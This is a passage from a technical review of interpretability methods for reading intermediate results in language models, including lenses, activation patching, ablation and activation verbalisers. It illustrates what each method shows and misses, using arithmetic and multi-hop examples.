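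A lens can't learn to do the arithmetic, but copies of the inputs a and b can affect its scores. Before normalisation, a score is a dot product, so each copy contributes to it separately. If the embeddings of numbers partly reflect their size, two copies of 30 might raise the score of 60 even if the model hasn't added them.

The reasoning behind the copy ceiling suggests a test for this. Let s(a, b) be the dot product between the activation and the direction for 60 when the problem contains a and b. Run four versions of Maya's problem and compute

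s(30, 30) + s(40, 20) − s(30, 20) − s(40, 30)

If the activations contain only copies of the numbers in the prompt, every term cancels and the result is zero. If the model adds the numbers, the first two problems give 60 and the others give 50 and 70, so the result should be positive. Generic mixing could also make it positive, but repeating the test with the friend taking stickers helps rule this out. The differences are then 0, 20, 10 and 10, so 60 should no longer stand out.

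The low accuracy of single-prompt probes on copied digits doesn't apply to a lens. That accuracy measures how well a probe generalises from its training questions to new ones, and a lens isn't trained on questions.

### What an edit can establish

A value that passes all these checks may still have no effect on the answer. Only an edit can test whether it does, and the common kinds of edit support different conclusions.

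| Edit | What a change in the answer shows | What no change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole activation | Something in the cell matters | Nothing in the cell matters, unless other cells or later layers make up for the loss |
| Swap one direction for another | Something along those directions matters | The value may be unused, or the model may represent it differently |
| Remove a direction (ablation) | The model needs something along it, or the edit did general damage | The model may have another copy, or the edit may have removed too little |

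Replacing the whole activation is the best way to rule a cell out because it doesn't depend on finding the value's direction, but it is a poor way to identify the value. At the end of the equation for b, replacing the whole activation changed Qwen's direct answer in 86% of Merin's pairs, but swapping only the copied digit's directions changed it in 83%. Similarly, the filler transplants in DeepSeek show which dots matter, but not which of their contents do.

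Later computation can also hide the effect of an edit. In the smaller Ouro model, replacing the answer's own directions after the first pass through the layers changed the output in only 0.9% of pairs, because the later passes undid the edit. Repeating the replacement after each of the first three passes changed the output in 91% of pairs.

Swapping a direction is more specific, and an answer that changes to exactly what the new value implies is good evidence that the model uses that value. But the direction may overlap with the final answer, as in the example with France and Paris, or with a copied input. In Merin's direct-answer problems, swapping b's directions changed the answer in 28% of pairs at one token and 35% at another. After he removed the overlap with the copied digit and the answer, the swaps changed the answer in only 1% and 3% of pairs.

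An edit can create an effect through a direction that the model wasn't using. Merin cites work by Makelov and colleagues on such *dormant directions*. Suppose the first component of an activation records a value that no later layer uses, while later layers do use the second component, which is always 0. One prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). If a researcher replaces only the part of the first activation along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the corresponding part of the second, the result is (0, −1). The output changes because the second component is no longer 0, even though that component doesn't record the value. Replacing the whole activation would give (−1, 0) and leave the output unchanged. A partial replacement is therefore suspect if it changes the output when replacing the whole activation doesn't.

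Removing overlaps makes a swap safer but also weaker. In the direct-answer test, only 35–54% of b's directions remained after Merin removed the copy and the answer. He then tried a similar removal on his five small models, where he knew the value mattered, and kept 26–44% of the value's directions. The swap failed to detect use in two of the five. In one of them the result was a clear "not used", although the same swap without the removal changed the answer in 97% of pairs.

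Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction, but it doesn't predict a particular new answer, so a wrong answer could mean that the model lost a value or that the edit did general damage. When Merin set the answer's component in Ouro to its average, the model wrote its original digit in only 31–32% of pairs. He then swapped in another problem's a + b, and neither this nor a random edit produced the intended digit more often than chance. The output was so disrupted that the failed swap is very weak evidence.

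The Anthropic team compared their broad J-lens ablation with removing random directions. The ablation harmed Claude's performance on grade-school mathematics less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. We would expect this difference if the removed directions held intermediate results, while general damage wouldn't obviously produce it. The experiment doesn't identify which results the directions held, because it removed ten of them at once at each token.

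Imperfect directions are a bigger problem for edits than for readings, according to the review. Ablating an imperfect direction removes only part of the concept, and steering more strongly against the concept also amplifies the direction's error. If the model writes several sentences, the edit may work just by making one word less likely, which changes all the text that follows.

A value can also matter for one task but not for another on the same text. The Anthropic team gave Claude short passages in various languages without naming the language. For a Spanish passage, the J-lens returned "Spanish" about equally often in four kinds of task. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it (García Márquez became Victor Hugo). But Claude still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence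 interrupted the text. Both tasks require information about the language, so Claude must also hold that information in a form that the swap didn't change.

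## What a failed reading does not prove

A search can miss an intermediate result, just as the swap missed the language of Claude's Spanish passage. If no method finds 81 in the activations on a system of equations, the model may not have computed 81, or it may hold 81 in a form that the methods can't decode.

How much a failed reading counts depends on how often the method misses values that are present. Suppose a value is as likely to be present as absent, and the method wrongly reports an absent value 2% of the time. If it finds 95% of the values that are present, a failed reading lowers the probability that the value is there from 50% to about 5%. If it finds only 40% of them, the probability is still

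(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.38

Researchers rarely know this detection rate, because measuring it requires cases in which they already know that the value is present.

### Values that have no token

Like an embedding, a lens direction stands for a single token, so the logit lens and the J-lens can't return a value that the model writes in several tokens. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) notes that Gemma 2 writes numbers digit by digit. It therefore has no token for 243. The logit lens could at best return "2", the digit the model would write first, but 111 whole numbers below 1,000 start with 2. The J-lens also counts effects on later tokens, so it might return "2", "4" and "3" together, but without their order. Llama 3 has a single token for 243, so a search for that number could succeed in Llama and fail in Gemma even if both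 models computed it.

Names and technical terms also split into several tokens. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the unstated step in one two-hop prompt is photosynthesis, and the best J-lens result was the fragment "phot". In a transcript about blackmail, the J-lens returned "black", which a reader could easily mistake for a colour.

To cover such words, the Anthropic team built a *template lens*. They listed about 12,700 common words and had Claude write short passages that each word would naturally complete, without using the word itself. For each word w they averaged the activations at the ends of its passages to get μ_w, and then computed the direction

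t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ is the average over all words, Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. The direction separates contexts in which the model is about to output w from contexts in which it is about to output something else. In a test on 126 multi-hop prompts whose unstated step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens found the step much less often as it got longer, while the template lens did about equally well at every length. Swapping the template for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed Claude's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German", but swapping the fragments "tch" and "beeth" did not. So Claude was using a value that the J-lens has no direction for.

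The template lens only covers words on its list, and it sometimes returns the answer too early, as the tuned lens does. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) avoid a fixed list with their *Concept Lens*, which takes high-ranking J-lens tokens as possible first pieces and has the model complete each one, given the prompt. To get a direction for each candidate, they tell the model to remember it, then add the sentence "The capital of France is Paris". They subtract the part of the activations that is common to all concepts, average the rest over that sentence, and compare the resulting direction with the activation they want to read. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B has to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon" and the unstated step is "black hole". The J-lens ranked "black" eighth, and the Concept Lens ranked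 "black hole" first.

Averaged over five models with 2,400 prompts each, the Concept Lens had the right concept in its top ten for 37% of prompts when it started from the J-lens, and for 55% when it started from the R-lens, another single-token lens. The template lens reached 22%. When Gong and colleagues added the right concept to the candidate list by hand, the rates for individual models rose from 23–62% to 80–99%. The activations were the same both times, so most of the failures came from the list. Gong and colleagues also report that the ranking depends on the activation being read, so a good list alone doesn't produce a match.

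### Numbers stored as angles

A value can also have its own token but be stored in a format that doesn't resemble it. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) models the activation for a number a as a linear combination of a itself and the pairs

cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each pair is a point on a circle that a goes round once every T numbers. On the circle with T = 10, for instance, the angle gives the last digit. Adding two numbers then amounts to adding their angles, as for 6 + 8:

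| Circle | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | What it says about the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | even |
| T = 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | ends in 4 or 9 |
| T = 10 | 216° | 288° | 504° − 360° = 144° | ends in 4 |
| T = 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | close to 14 |

The first three circles alone can't distinguish 4, 14 and 24. The last circle gives the approximate size, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise could turn 14 into 13 or 15. The model therefore needs several circles to determine the number.

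A lens can still work on this code. On the circle with T = 10, the direction for 4 has a cosine of 1 with 4, 0.81 with 3 and 5, and −1 with 9, so a separate direction for each digit works well. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the embeddings of numbers also break down into periodic components. These embeddings may line up with the code in the activations. A lens will fail if the circles in a middle layer lie in different directions from those in the unembedding, or if the model has completed only some of the circles.

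A method that expects numbers to lie along a line is more likely to fail. Sun and colleagues showed this with three-digit sums in Gemma 2 2B. They read the activation at the equals sign and tried to predict the first digit of the model's answer. A probe that fitted the digit as a straight-line function of the activation did poorly at every layer. A circular probe instead learned two directions, w₁ and w₂, and computed an angle from them:

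θ = atan2(w₁·h, w₂·h), digit = 10θ / 2π

It reached about 92% accuracy in the last layers, as did a classifier with a separate direction for each digit. With the straight-line probe alone, the researchers could have concluded that the activation held no answer. (The linear probe in the operator-precedence study had no such trouble with its small intermediate values.)

The format can also differ between models. *Convergent Evolution* trained models on addition from scratch and found that how the tokenizer split numbers determined whether a periodic code emerged.

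Some quantities have no natural token in any model. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied how Qwen3-4B carries digits when it adds three long numbers. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11. The carry into the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51 before rounding down, and 1 after. Qwen's activations varied smoothly with this fractional amount, not just with the whole carry. Wen and colleagues took these readings while Qwen was writing its answer. Maps of activations don't prove that the model uses the fractional amount, but Qwen's errors followed the pattern they expected from a model that rounds a noisy estimate. A search for number tokens would find at most the rounded carry.

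### Reaching the answer by another route

Sometimes the model computes a different intermediate result from the one the researcher expects. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as what month is six months after August. By layer 18, the model had added 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers turned into February. Llama represents the months on a circle of twelve, so a researcher might expect it to move six steps round that circle, but at the last token, probes could reliably find a circle of months only from layers 22–25.

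The evidence for 14 comes from patching. Feucht and colleagues learned which directions carry the result of each task at the last token, then copied that part of the activation from a question about months into an unrelated addition problem. The model gave the expected sum in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. It never answered with a month. Even when the patch came from month questions that Llama had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time. This is strong evidence because they learned the directions on each task separately, so the directions could not have been fitted to turn months into sums. A researcher looking for a position on the circle of months at layer 18 would have found nothing and missed the calculation.

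Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer 18 perceptron. The neurons fall into separate groups that each compute the sum for one of the circles, so the parts of 14 form in parallel.

A model that works with such parts might skip an expected step. To compute 2ab − 21 with ab = 51, it could work out that the result ends in 1 (because 2 × 1 − 1 = 1) and that it is about 80 (because 100 − 20 = 80). It could then combine these to get 81 without ever representing 102. This route is hypothetical, but it would fit the results of Brauer and colleagues, who found 102 in DeepSeek's activations far less often than 81. If the model did work this way, a search would correctly find no 102, but that would not show whether the model had calculated the answer.

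### Words the J-lens can't see

Words in the prompt are a useful test of a lens because we know the model has received them. Zahedi and colleagues tried swapping such words in Gemma, using antonyms and French translations. Swaps with either lens's directions worked for at most 7% of pairs, but copying the whole activation from a prompt with the new word worked for 80% of the antonyms and 88% of the translations. So the activation held information that the directions did not capture.

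The readings failed in the same way. At layer 4, the J-lens ranked these words only about 200th at their own tokens, whereas it ranked country names first or second from layer 1 on. Words with more senses in WordNet, a lexical database that lists 24 senses for "flat" and one for "decorative", tended to rank worse. The correlation was 0.45 for the antonym words and 0.71 for the translation words.

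Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to averaging. The J-lens keeps the effects that a word has in most contexts, and a word with many senses has few such effects until its sense is clear from the context, at around layer 16. This seems plausible, though common words also tend to have more senses, so frequency could explain part of the correlation. For some words, the J-lens works only after later tokens have taken over the information. This had happened by layer 21 for "comfortable", which first entered the J-lens's top five at layer 23.

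Bridge entities such as Texas are names, so the problem should affect them less. For other words, a researcher can put the word into a prompt and see whether the lens returns it at that token, and in which layers, before treating a failed search as evidence.

A model can also use a property of the text without representing its name. The Anthropic team gave Claude a passage in British spelling and asked for the next word. Claude answered "colour", but the dialect's name appeared in the J-lens at few or no positions. When they asked which dialect the passage used, the name appeared at several positions in the same passage. Claude needed to recognise the dialect both times, but whether the name appeared depended on the question.

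A failed search is informative about intermediate results only in a limited range of layers. In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens returns mostly noise, and the Anthropic team don't know whether those layers contain nothing Claude could put into words or whether the lens can't read them. Barez and colleagues add that in late layers the readings collapse towards the model's output.

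Even there, the logit lens may read the wrong directions. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) describes a Qwen3 model that miscounts items in a text, although probes recover the correct count almost perfectly from the activations at those items. A probe might do some of the counting itself, as with the letters earlier. But if the activations do contain the count, the logit lens could miss it for the same reason the model gets it wrong, since both use the same unembedding.

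### No visible steps in a looped model

Huginn is a 3.5-billion-parameter model designed to think longer without writing more. It passes each token through the same four layers repeatedly, so one might expect it to solve a problem step by step. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for such steps in small calculations such as 2 × 3 + 1, which Huginn had to answer directly. They ran the loop 16 times, which makes 68 layers in total, including two before the loop and two after it.

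Researchers read Huginn's activations with the logit lens and with a *coda lens*, which first runs the activation through the model's two final layers. The output of each lens changed sharply from layer to layer. After the fourth layer of the loop, the logit lens returned words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits from the same activation. After the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned words such as "answers". Someone who used only one lens on one layer could easily have concluded that Huginn wasn't processing numbers at all.

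For the main test, they kept 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and whose intermediate result and answer were different single digits. They read each lens at the last token, in the layer where that lens worked best. If Huginn worked in steps, the intermediate result (6 in the example) should have moved up the rankings before the answer (7). On average, both rose quickly in the first few rounds, and the answer ranked higher. Around the sixth round, the order reversed in most examples, which Lu and colleagues suggest may mean that the model re-evaluates its answer.

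One explanation is that Huginn took no intermediate steps. The lenses could read digits at the chosen layers, so the failure wasn't due to a general inability to read numbers. Huginn also solved only 19% of the full set of 2,000 questions, so some of the 67 correct answers may have been guesses or memorised sums. Its results on grade-school word problems also fit this explanation. Going from 4 to 32 rounds raised its accuracy only from 3.1% to 4.9%, while a written chain of thought gave 24.9% under the strict scoring.

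The other explanation is that the measurement missed the steps. The study took one reading per round, so if Huginn multiplied and added within the same four layers, both results would first appear in the same reading. Huginn could also have computed the 6 at an earlier token. The study's only baseline was the word "the", which can't show whether 6 rose as an intermediate result or only because numbers in general became more likely.

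The readings are evidence against a slow calculation that spreads its steps over several rounds. They can't distinguish a model that takes no steps from one that takes them quickly. Lu and colleagues don't rule out hidden steps, and they suggest activation patching as a next test. Huginn's low accuracy also makes it a poor guide to what larger looped models do.

### Describing an activation in sentences

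An *activation verbaliser* avoids several of these problems because it describes an activation in sentences. It is a copy of the model trained to turn a single activation into text, while a second copy learns to reconstruct the activation from that text. The verbaliser receives neither the prompt nor the output, and it doesn't need a list of expected results. Its text can include numbers and names of any length, a method, or a relation between two values.

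In July 2026, researchers tested public verbalisers for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 fairly easy competition problems for school students. The models had to answer immediately. Each prompt included ten solved examples and stated the problem five times, which improved accuracy a little. Each verbaliser described the activation at the last token before the answer, about two thirds of the way through the layers, and a language model graded the description.

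Qwen's verbaliser was of little use. The table gives the results for Gemma's and Llama's verbalisers on the 123 easiest problems. Gemma and Llama each solved 45 of these problems.

| The description | Gemma, right | Gemma, wrong | Llama, right | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mentions the model's answer | 84% | 47% | 78% | 38% |
| singles that answer out | 42% | 0% | 44% | 10% |
| at least hints at how the model got it | 76% | 14% | 60% | 21% |
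| resembles a chain of thought | 16% | 1% | 16% | 0% |

The verbalisers' descriptions often included a correct answer, but about half of those descriptions featured another number about as prominently. A coherent chain appeared for only about seven of each model's 45 correct answers. In one of the best chains, Gemma's description of a problem about the slope of a line included the formula, a calculated value and the final answer.

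Even the good descriptions may not report what the model did. A verbaliser that can recover the problem and guess the answer from the activation could make up the reasoning in between, and several checks suggest that this happens. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write imitation descriptions from the problem statements alone. The best of ten imitations reconstructed the activation as accurately as the real description did, though a single imitation usually didn't. The researchers also varied only the price of a can of soup in one problem and compared the resulting activations. For all three models, the average of these activations was closer to each activation than the verbaliser's reconstruction was. The reconstruction error was therefore larger than the differences a description of the calculation would have to capture.

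In another case, a description seemed to reveal why Gemma had made a mistake. The problem asked for the smallest number with composite neighbours. The description mentioned Carmichael numbers, a special kind of composite number, and Gemma's wrong answer was the smallest one. But when the researchers gave Gemma only the problem and the wrong answer and asked it to invent a description, it mentioned Carmichael numbers in three of ten attempts. Editing the mistake out of the real description and steering Gemma with that edit produced the correct answer, but the same kind of edit from another problem also did so 17% of the time.

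The clearest sign of made-up output came from a related tool that answers questions about Qwen3 8B's activations. Given the activations from the problem's text, it reliably wrote convincing solutions that led to the correct answer, and it did so just as often when Qwen had got the problem badly wrong.

A verbaliser removes the limit of one word per direction, but it can make an error that lenses don't, which is to invent a plausible solution when it can't read an activation. A lens that fails often returns obvious nonsense, such as "friendships" in the middle of a sum. The Anthropic team tried to reduce this risk with an *oracle lens*, which describes an activation in short phrases. They first trained the part that turns phrases back into directions, then kept it fixed so that it couldn't adapt to invented details. The phrases accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, after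 rescaling, so the oracle lens must also miss a lot.

The lack of a coherent description doesn't show that the model had no coherent reasoning, either. The model may not have computed an answer by two thirds of its depth. Gemma and Llama also solved only 15% and 18% of the full set, so on many problems there may have been little reasoning to describe. A description is evidence of a calculation only if it reconstructs the activation better than text written from the problem and the answer alone.
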